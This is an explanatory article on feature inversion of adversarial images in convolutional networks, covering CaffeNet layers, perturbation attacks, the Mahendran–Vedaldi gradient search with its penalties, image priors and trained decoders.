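# Feature inversion of adversarial images: seeing what a perturbation has changed inside a convolutional network

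## What an adversarial perturbation does to a network's layers, and why one would invert them

Feature inversion reconstructs an image from the numbers that a neural network computes at one of its inner layers. Researchers developed it to find out how much information about a picture remains as the network processes it. It can also be used on adversarial images, which someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. The reconstruction then shows roughly what the inner numbers represent after the alteration, which may be the original scene, the object the attacker wanted the network to report, a mixture of the two, or nothing recognisable.

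### From pixels to scores

A convolutional neural network, a standard design for recognising images, takes in a grid of pixel values and passes it through a chain of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers, called its features or activations, from the numbers it receives. The notation φ(x) denotes the features that a given layer outputs for an image x.

Most of the early layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights learned in training. Each filter slides across the layer's input, and at every position the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. Arranged by position, these sums form a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative value with zero. Pooling shrinks the maps. *How Convolutional Neural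 Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of max-pooling that keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Both steps lose information, because ReLU turns −3 and −30 alike into zero, and max-pooling doesn't record where in the block the largest value was.

The receptive field of a feature is the patch of the input image that can affect it. It widens with depth because each layer combines neighbouring values from the layer below. In the last few layers, which are fully connected, each number is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the preceding layer. The final layer outputs a score for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

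CaffeNet, a close copy of the 2012 network AlexNet, is a convenient example because much of the early work on inverting features used it or a similar network. It has five convolutional and three fully connected layers and sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge. The table's layer sizes down to FC7 come from *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016), and its receptive fields and number of scores come from *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014).

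| Layer | Numbers in the layer | Receptive field, pixels across |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 × 227 × 227 = 154,587 | – |
| Conv2 (second convolution) | 256 × 27 × 27 = 186,624 | 51 |
| Conv3 (third convolution) | 384 × 13 × 13 = 64,896 | 99 |
| Pool5 (last pooling) | 256 × 6 × 6 = 9,216 | 195 |
| FC7 (fully connected) | 4,096 | whole image |
| FC8 (class scores) | 1,000 | whole image |

The second convolution outputs more numbers than the image contains, but FC7 outputs about 38 times fewer than the image. Many different images can therefore produce the same, or nearly the same, deep features. An image that produces a given set of features is called a pre-image of that set.

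### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err although it resembles a valid input to a human. Adding a perturbation δ to a source image x gives the attacked image x + δ. The perturbation budget ε caps the change to any single pixel value. Sabour and colleagues mostly used a budget of 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 4% of the range, and found the distortion negligible to the eye. In the best-known example, which Wiyatno and colleagues reproduce, the network GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda, but after a faint, noise-like perturbation it labels the photograph as a gibbon with high confidence.

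Arithmetic on the first layer helps explain why such a small perturbation can have a large effect. A first-layer filter in CaffeNet covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. If each pixel value can move by ε, the filter's output can move by as much as ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This happens when every pixel value shifts in the direction of its weight's sign. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out when the filter sums over the pixels. A perturbation cannot line up with every filter at once, but an attacker who knows the weights can compute the compromise that moves the later layers furthest. Early explanations attributed the effect to the linearity of deep networks in roughly this way, which is probably only part of the reason.

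Attacks with the same budget can have different aims. A label attack optimises only the network's output scores and places no condition on the inner layers. It raises the classification error for the correct class or, in a targeted version, lowers the error for a class the attacker has picked. Most published attacks were of this type when Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu surveyed them in *FDA* (2019).

A feature-matching attack uses a source image and a guide image of a different object. It alters the source, within the budget, to bring its features at a chosen inner layer as close as possible to the guide's. Sabour and colleagues introduced this attack for deep networks. Their objective includes no class label, but the network nearly always assigns the altered image to the guide's class.

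A feature-disrupting attack pushes the inner features away from those of the source image, without steering them toward those of a guide. Ganeshan and colleagues propose an attack that does this throughout the network by weakening activations that were strong for the source and strengthening those that were weak.

### Between the picture and the label

An image of a panda and its adversarially perturbed copy differ by only a few grey levels per pixel, yet the network classifies them as different animals. The network's layers amplify a difference too small to see until it changes the classification, but we can't tell from the predicted label alone how this happens.

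The last layer shows why. The score of class c is a weighted sum, w_c · φ(x) + b_c, where φ(x) is the input to that layer, w_c the weights for the class and b_c a constant. For "gibbon" to overtake "panda", the attack needs

(w_gibbon − w_panda) · φ(x + δ) + (b_gibbon − b_panda) > 0,

and similar inequalities for the other classes. In CaffeNet φ(x) has 4,096 coordinates at this point. An attack can satisfy the inequalities by moving the features a modest distance in a well-chosen direction and leaving most of what they encode about the panda in place. It can also satisfy them by replacing the panda's features with those of a real gibbon, or with a pattern that no natural photograph produces. All of these give the same label. They have different consequences, however, for anything else that draws on the features, such as a system that writes captions.

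The obvious thing to examine is the change itself, which at any layer is

φ(x + δ) − φ(x).

The change a perturbation makes to a layer's features is trivial to compute but hard to interpret. At Pool5 it is a list of 9,216 unlabeled positive and negative numbers. A feature's contribution depends on the weights of all the layers above it and on which other features are active, so even a large change in one coordinate has no fixed meaning.

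Reducing the list to a single distance is of limited help. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that a Euclidean distance of 0.1 can be very large if features lie close together, while one of 100,000 can be very small if they are spread out. Scaling the distance fixes this problem, but the result still measures only how much the features changed. Ganeshan and colleagues measured the cosine distance between original and attacked features just before the last layer of ResNet-152, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Under a label attack aimed at the least likely class, the distance was 0.60. That suggests heavy damage, but they argue that features from such attacks still carry useful information for captioning and similar tasks.

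### Turning features back into a picture

Feature inversion turns the list of numbers into an image a person can look at. An algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the new image's features match the given ones. An image prior, which favors natural-looking images, guides the choice among the many pre-images. To study an attack, one inverts φ(x) and φ(x + δ) separately and compares the two pictures. Inverting the difference directly would make little sense, because it generally has negative entries and no image produces negative features after a ReLU.

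The attacked image is itself an exact pre-image of its own features, so a reconstruction that looked like a panda would be correct even if the attack had made those features identical to a gibbon's. Mahendran and Vedaldi touch on this when they discuss an apparent contradiction between inversion, which suggests that features preserve much of the image, and adversarial attacks, which show that an imperceptible change can alter the predicted class. They resolve it by noting that the attacks inject structured, high-frequency noise, which is very unlikely to occur in natural images. An image prior penalises such noise, so inversion tends to favour a different pre-image, one without the perturbation. If that smoother picture shows a gibbon, then the features at this layer are close to those of an image that a person would also call a gibbon.

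### Activation maximisation and saliency maps

Two other techniques also use a network's gradients to produce pictures. Activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, searches for an image that excites a chosen neuron or class as strongly as possible. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to ImageNet classes. They started from a blank image and maximised the class score minus a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting images show typical parts of an object, often repeated. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, put activation maximisation and inversion under one objective, where they differ in one term. Inversion minimises the distance to the features of a particular image, whereas activation maximisation rewards large values in the selected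 features and has no reference image.

A "gibbon" image made by activation maximisation depends on the network's weights and the settings of the search. It would be the same if nobody had attacked the panda, so it cannot show what the attack did. The method is more closely linked to attacks by its gradient steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, observe that the same steps can generate adversarial examples, and that without a prior they tend to yield high-frequency patterns that strongly excite the target neuron but mean nothing to a person.

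A saliency map is computed for a particular image. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of the derivative of one class score with respect to every pixel, keeping the largest value across the three colour channels. This requires only a single backward pass through the network. The map marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the score. On the attacked panda, a map for "gibbon" might highlight the animal's head. That would show where the gibbon score is sensitive, but not whether the features at some layer describe a panda's head or a gibbon's.

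The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus resembles inversion more closely, since it projects activations back into image space, but it also uses the position of the maximum in each pooling block, recorded during the original forward pass. The projection therefore contains geometric information that the features alone do not. Inversion, as Mahendran and Vedaldi define it, uses the features of one layer and no other information about the image.

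### From Williams to attacked images

Inversion is much older than the networks discussed here. In 1986, Ronald Williams described how to invert a network by backpropagating error to adjust the input while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights. Linden and Kindermann published a similar method for multilayer networks in 1989. Neither method used natural-image priors. In the early 2010s, computer vision researchers also reconstructed images from hand-designed features. Weinzaepfel and colleagues did this in 2011 for SIFT, a descriptor of local image patches, and Vondrick and colleagues did it in 2013 for HOG, which counts edge directions in small cells.

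In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi combined these lines of work by adding natural-image priors to the gradient-based approach. They applied it to every layer of an AlexNet-type network and found that several layers retained photographically accurate information about the image.

Within a year, Sabour and colleagues had applied inversion to adversarial images, in a paper first posted in November 2015 that appears to contain the earliest such use. They had altered source images so that their features imitated those of a guide image, and they asked whether the internal representations resembled the source, the guide or some combination. For each example they took the source, the guide and three attacked images, one optimised at each of Conv3, Pool5 and FC7, and inverted all five from each of those layers. The inversions of the attacked images looked more like the source in the lower layers and more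 like the guide in the higher ones. In 2019, Ganeshan and colleagues applied the same method to label attacks to find out whether the deep features of those images still held usable information about the source.

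## How to reconstruct an image from one layer

The standard way to invert a layer is the gradient search that Mahendran and Vedaldi described in 2014.

### The search, step by step

1. Pass the image x₀ through the network as far as the chosen layer and record its features, φ₀ = φ(x₀).
2. Fill a trial image x with random noise.
3. Pass x through the same layers and measure how far its features are from φ₀. Add penalties for properties that natural images rarely have. The total is the objective, E(x).
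4. Compute the derivative of E with respect to every pixel value by backpropagation, the chain-rule calculation that training uses to find derivatives with respect to the weights.
5. Change the pixels so as to lower E.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a few hundred iterations, then cut the learning rate tenfold and carry on until E stops falling.
7. Add the average ImageNet image back before displaying the result, because CaffeNet works on images from which this average has gone.

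Only step 1 uses the original image, so everything in the final picture comes from that one layer's features or from the penalties.

The update in step 5 uses momentum:

μ ← 0.9 μ − η ∇E(x)

x ← x + μ

Here ∇E(x) is the list of derivatives from step 4, η is the learning rate, and μ is a running total in which older gradients shrink by a tenth at each iteration. If the gradient at a pixel stays the same across iterations, the steps grow to ten times the size that one gradient alone would produce. If the gradient flips sign every time, successive gradients largely cancel.

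This search is not guaranteed to find the lowest possible E, since the layers are non-linear and E can have many local minima. Mahendran and Vedaldi defend gradient descent on practical grounds, because it already works for training such networks, which is arguably the harder problem.

### The terms of the objective

The full objective is

E(x) = ‖φ(σx) − φ₀‖² / ‖φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x).

The first term is the squared distance between the two sets of features, divided by the squared norm of the recorded set. It equals 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image that produces no activation. This division puts layers with large and small activations on the same scale, so the penalties have similar weight in each layer.

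The constant σ is the average Euclidean norm of natural images in a training set. The search works on a rescaled image x whose norm is about 1 and multiplies it by σ before passing it to the network. This restores the usual range of pixel values, which the biases in the first few layers are suited to.

R_α is the α-norm penalty, which keeps pixel values within a sensible range:

R_α(x) = Σ |x_i|^α, with α = 6.

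The sum runs over all pixel values after subtracting the mean. Because the exponent is so high, the penalty is negligible inside the intended range and rises steeply outside it. A pixel value at half the limit adds 1/64 as much to the penalty as one at the limit, and a value at twice the limit adds 64 times as much. The feature term can't reliably keep pixel values in range, because some networks contain normalisation layers that cancel most of the effect of higher brightness or contrast.

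R_V is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

R_V(x) = Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^(β/2).

The standard version has β = 1, but Mahendran and Vedaldi used β = 2. Suppose brightness has to rise by 100 grey levels across ten pixels. With β = 1, a single jump of 100 gets the same penalty as ten steps of 10, because only the total change counts. With β = 2, the penalty is 10,000 for the jump and 1,000 in total for the ten steps.

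The choice of β matters because pooling and widely spaced filters sample the image at intervals, so the features constrain it tightly at the sampled positions and loosely in between. With β = 1, a reconstruction can match the features at a low penalty by staying nearly flat except for an isolated spike at each sampled position. The penalty for a spike is roughly its height times its perimeter, and a spike one pixel wide has almost no perimeter. These spikes appear as a regular grid of dots in the reconstruction. Setting β to 2 removes them by penalizing their steep sides more heavily, but it also penalizes real edges more heavily, so the picture looks washed out.

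For colour images, the search computes both penalties on each colour channel and adds them up.

### Setting the penalty weights

The weights λ_α and λ_V should make each penalty comparable in size to the feature term. Suppose that most pixel values in the full-size image σx have a magnitude near some limit B. Then R_α(x) is about HWB^α/σ^α, where H and W are the image's height and width, and the weight that brings the penalty to about 1 is the reciprocal:

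λ_α ≈ σ^α / (HWB^α).

Mahendran and Vedaldi used λ_α = 2.16 × 10⁸. With H = W = 227 and B = 128, we can work backwards to the σ that this implies:

(σ/128)⁶ ≈ 2.16 × 10⁸ × 227² ≈ 1.11 × 10¹³, so σ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁴.

A norm of that size, spread over CaffeNet's 154,587 input values, means a typical deviation of about 49 grey levels from the mean, which is plausible for a photograph. The weight looks enormous only because the entries of x are small. A typical entry is about 0.0025, and its sixth power is below 10⁻¹⁵.

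A similar argument for total variation gives λ_V ≈ σ^β / (HW(aB)^β), where a is the typical change between neighbouring pixels as a fraction of B. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest 1% as an example. With the σ above, λ_V would be about 4,300, almost 90 times the largest weight in their experiments, so the rule is evidently only a starting point for this penalty.

They settled the weights by trying values a factor of ten apart and looking at both the feature error and the pictures:

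- 0.5 for layers 1–6, up to the ReLU after the second convolution
- 5 for layers 7–12, up to the ReLU after the fourth convolution
- 50 for layers 13–20, from the fifth convolution to the class scores

Mahendran and Vedaldi could have chosen the penalty strength automatically from feature error alone, but they preferred to judge partly by eye because they wanted a picture that means something to a person. In a small study for the 2016 journal version, 13 people compared inversions made with different penalty strengths, and the results favoured strong penalties for very deep layers. Some of the smoothness of a deep reconstruction therefore comes from the settings.

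### How closely the features match

The 2014 experiment counted each convolution, ReLU, pooling and normalisation step as a separate layer, which gave 20 layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of them for 100 images from the ImageNet validation set, none of which the network had seen in training. They measured the error as

‖φ(x*) − φ(x₀)‖ / N,

where x* is the reconstruction and N is the average distance between the features of two different images among the 100. An error of 100% would thus mean that the reconstruction's features were as far from the target as those of an unrelated photograph.

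The table gives the average error in per cent for each total-variation weight. Bold type marks the weight they chose for that layer.

| Layer | λ_V = 0.5 | λ_V = 5 | λ_V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Conv1 | **10.0** | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| 2 ReLU1 | **11.3** | 22.4 | 45.2 |
| 3 Pool1 | **21.9** | 30.3 | 54.1 |
| 4 Norm1 | **20.3** | 28.2 | 48.1 |
| 5 Conv2 | **12.4** | 20.0 | 39.7 |
| 6 ReLU2 | **12.9** | 17.4 | 32.8 |
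| 7 Pool2 | 15.5 | **18.2** | 32.7 |
| 8 Norm2 | 15.9 | **18.4** | 32.4 |
| 9 Conv3 | 14.5 | **14.4** | 25.6 |
| 10 ReLU3 | 16.5 | **15.1** | 26.9 |
| 11 Conv4 | 14.9 | **13.3** | 23.3 |
| 12 ReLU4 | 13.8 | **14.0** | 23.9 |
| 13 Conv5 | 12.6 | 15.4 | **25.7** |
| 14 ReLU5 | 15.6 | 13.9 | **20.1** |
| 15 Pool5 | 16.6 | 15.5 | **19.0** |
| 16 FC6 | 12.4 | 14.2 | **18.6** |
| 17 ReLU6 | 15.8 | 13.7 | **18.7** |
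| 18 FC7 | 12.8 | 15.4 | **17.1** |
| 19 ReLU7 | 10.5 | 10.8 | **15.5** |
| 20 FC8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | **8.5** |

The error does not rise steadily with depth. At the chosen penalty weights, it is 10% at the first convolution, mostly between 13% and 20% after that, and 8.5% at the class scores. The largest jump, from 14.0% at ReLU4 to 25.7% at Conv5, comes almost entirely from a tenfold increase in the penalty weight. With a weight of 5, the error at Conv5 is only 15.4%. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the penalty weight.

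The error also varies a good deal between images. At Pool5 it averages 19.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If an attacked image has an error of 21% at that layer and its source has 18%, the difference is well within the ordinary spread between photographs.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that a deep network was not much harder to invert than a hand-designed descriptor, though they had expected it to be. The same method left an average error of 28% on HOG, one such descriptor.

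### Why a low error can go with a scrambled picture

FC8 has the lowest error of any layer by this measure, yet its reconstructions are among the least faithful. Pool1's reconstructions are close to the original photograph, even though its error is 21.9%, more than twice FC8's.

The error compares features, and FC8 has only 1,000 of them, while an image has 154,587 pixel values. Near any given image, the pixels can therefore change in at least 153,587 independent directions without affecting the class scores, to a first approximation. Many different images can match the scores, and very little in the search favors those with an animal's eyes and legs in their original positions. Pool1 features constrain the image far more tightly. The remaining error there may come largely from fine texture that the smoothness penalty suppresses.

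A second check in the journal version supports the same conclusion. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the reconstructions through the full network and counted how often it gave them the same class as the original image. With suitable weights, the figure stayed above 80% in most cases, including for reconstructions of deep layers that look very odd to a person. The check is useful because it shows whether an error of 10% or 20% is small enough to preserve the predicted class, but it doesn't show that the reconstruction looks like the original.

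In the extreme case, the reconstructed image has no recognisable content. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, worked backwards from class probabilities for handwritten digits without any image prior. The resulting images looked like random noise, yet the networks gave the intended digit a probability of at least 0.9. These were small fully connected networks and vision transformers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to convolutional networks, but convolutional networks also map many different inputs to the same output, which is what makes such images possible.

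For an attacked image, a low feature error means that the search succeeded. To judge whether the reconstruction contains the source or the target object, we also need to see what an ordinary photograph looks like when reconstructed from the same layer.

### What comes back at each depth

The first few layers of CaffeNet and AlexNet are nearly invertible, so reconstructions from them are almost identical to the original photograph. Reconstructions become blurrier through the remaining convolutional layers but keep the details of the particular scene. For example, a red fox reconstructed from Conv5 is still recognisably the same fox in the same pose.

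By contrast, inverting a fully connected layer produces an image made of parts that are similar but not identical to those in the original, and often in different places. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a photograph of a flamingo from ReLU7 and FC8, they got several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. Even so, some visual elements of the original survive in the 1,000 class scores.

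The architecture probably explains much of this. Pool5 still has a 6 × 6 grid, so each of its features corresponds to a region of the image. A feature in FC6 is a weighted sum over the whole grid and can take the same value for many arrangements of the same parts.

An abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet class gave similar results. Every layer preserved something distinctive about the pattern, so the reconstructions do not depend on the image showing one of the 1,000 classes.

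In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted VGG-M, which resembles AlexNet but has more filters and samples the image more densely, and VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers with small 3 × 3 filters. VGG-M gave sharper pictures than AlexNet. VGG-16 lost detail more gradually, and the fox's nose and eyes were still clear in the last group of convolutions. The layer number alone is therefore a poor guide to what to expect. Conv5 of AlexNet corresponds to a group of three layers in VGG-16 that come after ten other convolutions.

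Some oddities in clean reconstructions could easily be mistaken for effects of an attack. Objects tend to appear enlarged in reconstructions from deep layers of VGG-16. In one inversion from FC7, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph, and in another the patches of an abstract painting were about 70% larger. Inversions from VGG-16's fully connected layers may also contain large green areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the green to the network, since the penalties treat all colour channels alike.

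The baseline for an attacked image is therefore a reconstruction of the clean image from the same network and layer, with the same settings. An FC7 reconstruction of an attacked panda image may show two heads and a green background, but a reconstruction of the clean image might have similar distortions. Gibbon markings in a Conv3 reconstruction would indicate a change, because Conv3 normally preserves the scene.

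### Refinements to the search

The 2016 version of the method keeps the same basic objective but is easier to tune. It rescales both penalties to be close to 1 for a typical image, leaving a single constant, C, which multiplies the feature term. For AlexNet, C is 300 up to the third convolution and its ReLU, 100 for the fourth, 20 for the fifth, and 1 from Pool5 onwards. As before, regularisation is weak for shallow layers and strong for deep ones. The error is now measured relative to the size of the target features, so the 10–20% that Mahendran and Vedaldi report for large C is not comparable with the percentages in the table above.

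The α-norm now acts on the length of each pixel's red-green-blue vector, because separate penalties on the three channels might slightly bias the colours. A hard limit prevents that length from exceeding 160. The α-norm remains as a soft penalty because pixels tended to cluster at the limit without it.

The algorithm also uses jitter, a technique borrowed from Google's work on "inceptionism". At each iteration it shifts the trial image by a small random number of pixels before passing it through the network. Because the sampling grid falls on different pixels each time, its pattern does not build up in the reconstruction. The maximum shift depends on the stride, the distance in the input between neighbouring features. For the fully connected layers of AlexNet, the stride is 32 pixels and the shift is at most 7. The search also adapts the step size for each pixel value to the size of its recent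 gradients. It runs for 300 iterations with jitter, then for 50 without it at a tenth of the learning rate.

Laplacian-pyramid gradient normalisation changes the optimisation steps instead of the objective. It became known through Google's DeepDream code, which used it for activation maximisation. A Laplacian pyramid splits an image into bands of detail from fine to coarse. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015) describes how to build one by repeatedly blurring and shrinking the image, then enlarging each smaller copy and subtracting it from the copy one size up. These differences and the smallest copy are enough to rebuild the image exactly. The normalisation splits the gradient in the same way, divides each band by its standard deviation and adds the bands back together. Fine texture usually dominates the raw gradient, so this lets broad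 shapes develop at a similar pace.

This gives smoother pictures without an explicit penalty, but the resulting step no longer follows the gradient of E and does not shrink as the search approaches a minimum. Anyone using it for inversion therefore has to lower the learning rate on a schedule and check the final feature error separately.

*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023), following 2017 work by Olah and colleagues, describes a more recent method that gets a similar effect by searching over the image's Fourier coefficients, with its colours decorrelated. Each coefficient controls a wave across the entire image, so one step can alter broad shapes. The method uses the absolute difference between features, jitter of one pixel, and 512 steps of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.05.

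All of these methods run a new search for every image. A trained decoder, a second network that maps features directly to pixels, is much faster. However, *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) explains that the decoder returns a blurred average of the images that could have produced the features.

### Newer networks and recent results

Most of the evidence above comes from 2012–14 networks. More recent work examines how much damage to the features an inversion can tolerate and how well the method works on newer architectures.

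In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the convolutional features of 64 ImageNet images in VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and then inverted them. They measured the damage by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation coefficient. In the lower layers, noise that moved the features by 0.7 (a correlation of 0.3 with the original features) still allowed reconstructions within 0.1 of the original image. Their optional prior, an untrained network that generates the trial image, doesn't seem to account for this result, since the tolerance was much smaller when they removed VGG19 and applied the noise directly to pixels.

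Redundancy is the likely reason. At the layer used for illustration, VGG19 outputs about 800,000 numbers for an image with about 150,000 pixel values. Most random changes to those numbers produce a set of features that no image has, so the search finds the nearest set that an image can produce, which is close to the original. A large distance between clean and attacked features therefore does not by itself imply that the scene has disappeared. The analogy with an attack is limited, though, because an attacked image produces its own features exactly, so they contain no impossible component for the search to discard.

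For newer convolutional networks, the original method gives much poorer pictures at the deepest layer. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) used it as a baseline on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Base. The paper measured structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and reaches 1 for identical images. On ImageNet, the original method scored between 0.06 and 0.09, and a trained decoder scored between 0.12 and 0.19.

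These scores come from a single-author preprint and measure something Mahendran and Vedaldi deliberately did not aim for. A sharp reconstruction of the fox, shifted slightly, would also score badly. Still, the scores are a reason not to assume that any convolutional layer will yield a near-photograph, as AlexNet's do.

They also leave open whether the features lack the information or the search fails to recover it. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) give evidence for the second explanation in *FeatInv*. They reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet images with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps, which they trained to follow a network's last feature map before its final pooling. Reconstructions from ResNet-50 generally had the right content in the right places, though colours and textures were often off. Those from ConvNeXt were close to the originals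 even in fine detail. The network's top prediction was the same for the original and the reconstruction in 63% of cases for ResNet-50 and 76% for ConvNeXt.

So a layer that yields a poor picture with a smoothness penalty can yield a good one with a stronger prior. However, the feature match is fairly loose, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.61 for ConvNeXt, where 1 means the same direction. A generator can also fail to use information that the features contain. When Neukirch and colleagues first averaged the feature map over all positions, the top predictions agreed in only 22% of cases for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 computes its class scores from that average, so the average must have contained the class information.

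In a second preprint, *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026) objects to the whole approach of matching features. Three searches from different random starts matched the target features about equally well, but the resulting images all resembled the input only weakly. Shu concludes that the features of one layer do not determine an image and proposes using information from the original forward pass to supply what is missing. The method traces the features back towards the input using the network's derivatives at the source image, with corrections calibrated on other images.

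This is useful for finding which parts of a known image a feature responds to, but less useful for finding what an attack has done to one layer. For an attacked image, the derivatives would depend on the activations of all the layers below. Many of those activations may still describe the source, so the source could appear in the picture even if the chosen layer no longer encoded it.

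## Choosing the image prior, and what it adds to the picture

An attacked image reproduces its own features exactly, so a search with no image prior could return that image with a feature error of zero. If the target object appears instead, the prior has led the search to reproduce the features with natural-looking content rather than with the perturbation.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, show how an inversion can also go wrong without a prior. They took a ResNet-50 with standard training and changed the pixels of one photograph, with no penalty or limit on the change, until its features in the second-to-last layer nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph. This computation is both an inversion of the second photograph's features and a feature-matching attack on the first photograph. The result tended to look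 almost identical to the first photograph, so it would have badly misled anyone who read it as a picture of the features.

The starting image acted as a prior in that experiment, because the search found a close match nearby and stopped there. Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise, and an inversion of an attacked image should do the same. A search that starts from the attacked image already has an exact match, and one that starts from the source image only has to find the perturbation again.

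### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose an image has only two properties. The amount of visible object content is u, and the strength of a fine noise pattern is v. A layer outputs one feature,

f = u + 20v,

so it is 20 times as sensitive to the noise as to the object. The source has u = 0 and v = 0, which gives f = 0. A real photograph of the target object has u = 1 and v = 0, which gives f = 1. The attack leaves u at 0 and sets v = 0.05, and this also gives f = 1. The layer's output is the same for the attacked image and the real object.

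Inverting f = 1 means choosing among all the pairs on the line u + 20v = 1. Let the prior select the pair with the smallest penalty, λ_u·u² + λ_v·v². At the minimum, v = 20(λ_u/λ_v)u, and substituting this into the constraint gives

u = 1 / (1 + 400 λ_u/λ_v).

If λ_v is 40,000 times λ_u, then u is about 0.99 and v about 0.0005, so the object appears. If the two weights are equal, u is about 0.0025 and v about 0.05, which is almost exactly the attacked image. The crossover is at λ_v = 400 λ_u, where u = 0.5. That ratio is the square of the layer's relative sensitivity to noise, so a more sensitive layer requires a stronger prior for the object to appear.

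The weak prior is no more faithful than the strong one, because a real photograph of the object also has f = 1, and equal weights would turn it into noise too. The strong prior does not put an object into every picture. The clean source has f = 0, so its inversion is u = 0 at any weights. The attack moved f from 0 to 1, and the prior determines only how the picture shows that change.

Real layers have many features, which restricts the choice of matching images. If we add a second feature, h = u + 10v, a real object gives (1, 1) and the attacked image gives (1, 0.5). Only u = 0, v = 0.05 gives (1, 0.5), so no prior can produce the object if the match must be exact.

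Practical searches, however, allow an imperfect match. If λ_v is high enough to hold v at zero and λ_u is negligible, the best compromise for the attacked image is u = 0.75. The reconstruction then shows most of an object, even though a real object would have given different features. The error reveals the problem, because the squared distance is 10% of the squared norm of the target features, whereas the same search on a real photograph of the object would reach zero. A reconstruction made with a strong prior is therefore hard to interpret unless this error is reported with it.

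### Hand-made penalties

The total-variation penalty with β = 2 acts much like a large λ_v. The penalty on a one-pixel checkerboard is about 2,000 times as large as on a smooth wave 100 pixels long with the same mean squared contrast, because neighbouring pixels differ by the pattern's full range in the checkerboard but hardly at all in the wave. Real perturbations are less regular than a checkerboard and real objects have sharp edges, so the gap is smaller in practice.

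When Mahendran and Vedaldi lowered the penalty weight considerably in 2014, the inversions still matched the features very accurately but barely resembled natural images. This corresponds to the equal-weights case above, except that u and v in that example measure departures from the source, so a weak prior gives back the source plus a perturbation. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search gives back noise instead, because it starts from noise and has no access to the source. A weakly penalised inversion of an attacked panda image is therefore unlikely to show a panda, and we can't infer anything about the attack when it doesn't.

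Their 2016 study describes the same effect as gradual, with random high-frequency components taking over as the penalty weakens. People who judged the reconstructions found those made with at least a little regularisation easier to understand at all four layers tested, from the first pooling layer to the class scores.

Mahendran and Vedaldi justify the prior by noting that networks are applied to natural images, so their behavior on other images is of comparatively little interest. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an attacked image is not a natural image. The penalty suppresses the attacker's noise, which they consider very unlikely in a natural image, so the reconstruction shows what a smoother image with roughly the attacked image's features would look like, but doesn't identify what in the attacked image the network responded to.

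The great advantage of these penalties for studying attacks is that they contain no information about pandas or gibbons, so a recognisable gibbon face has to come from the features and the weights of the network under study. The penalties themselves add blur and a bias towards broad shapes. The drawback is speed, since each search took about six seconds on the graphics processors of the time.

### Decoders that return an average

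A trained decoder replaces the penalty with what a second network has learned from photographs. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox built one for each layer of CaffeNet in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*. Each decoder enlarges a layer's features through a series of "up-convolutional" layers, each of which doubles the width and height of the grid and then applies learned filters. Training on ImageNet minimises the squared difference between the output pixels and the original photograph.

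Training the decoder on squared error causes the blur. Suppose the features are compatible with two equally common photographs, and a certain pixel is 0 in one and 100 in the other. Guessing 0 gives an average squared error of 5,000, because it is wrong by 100 half the time, while guessing 50 gives 2,500. The best output is always the mean of the compatible photographs, weighted by how common they are, so a panda that might face left or right becomes a smudge with two faint heads. If the decoder has trained well enough, blur therefore shows which details the features don't determine.

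The averages keep information that the gradient search loses. Reconstructions from CaffeNet's class scores kept the colours and rough positions of objects, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the higher layers were sharper but lost both. The features were the same, so the method caused the loss. A source object that seems to be missing from a penalised inversion may therefore still be present in the features.

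Dosovitskiy and Brox examined this with a photograph of a red apple, which they also recoloured green and blue. The decoder recovered the colour from the 1,000 class scores. They then either kept only the five largest scores or set those five to zero. The quality of the picture depended mostly on the many small values for the other classes and little on the top five. A label attack may need to change only a few of the largest scores, and a decoder could then still return the original scene from the rest. The apple experiment doesn't test this, because an attack can also disturb the small values.

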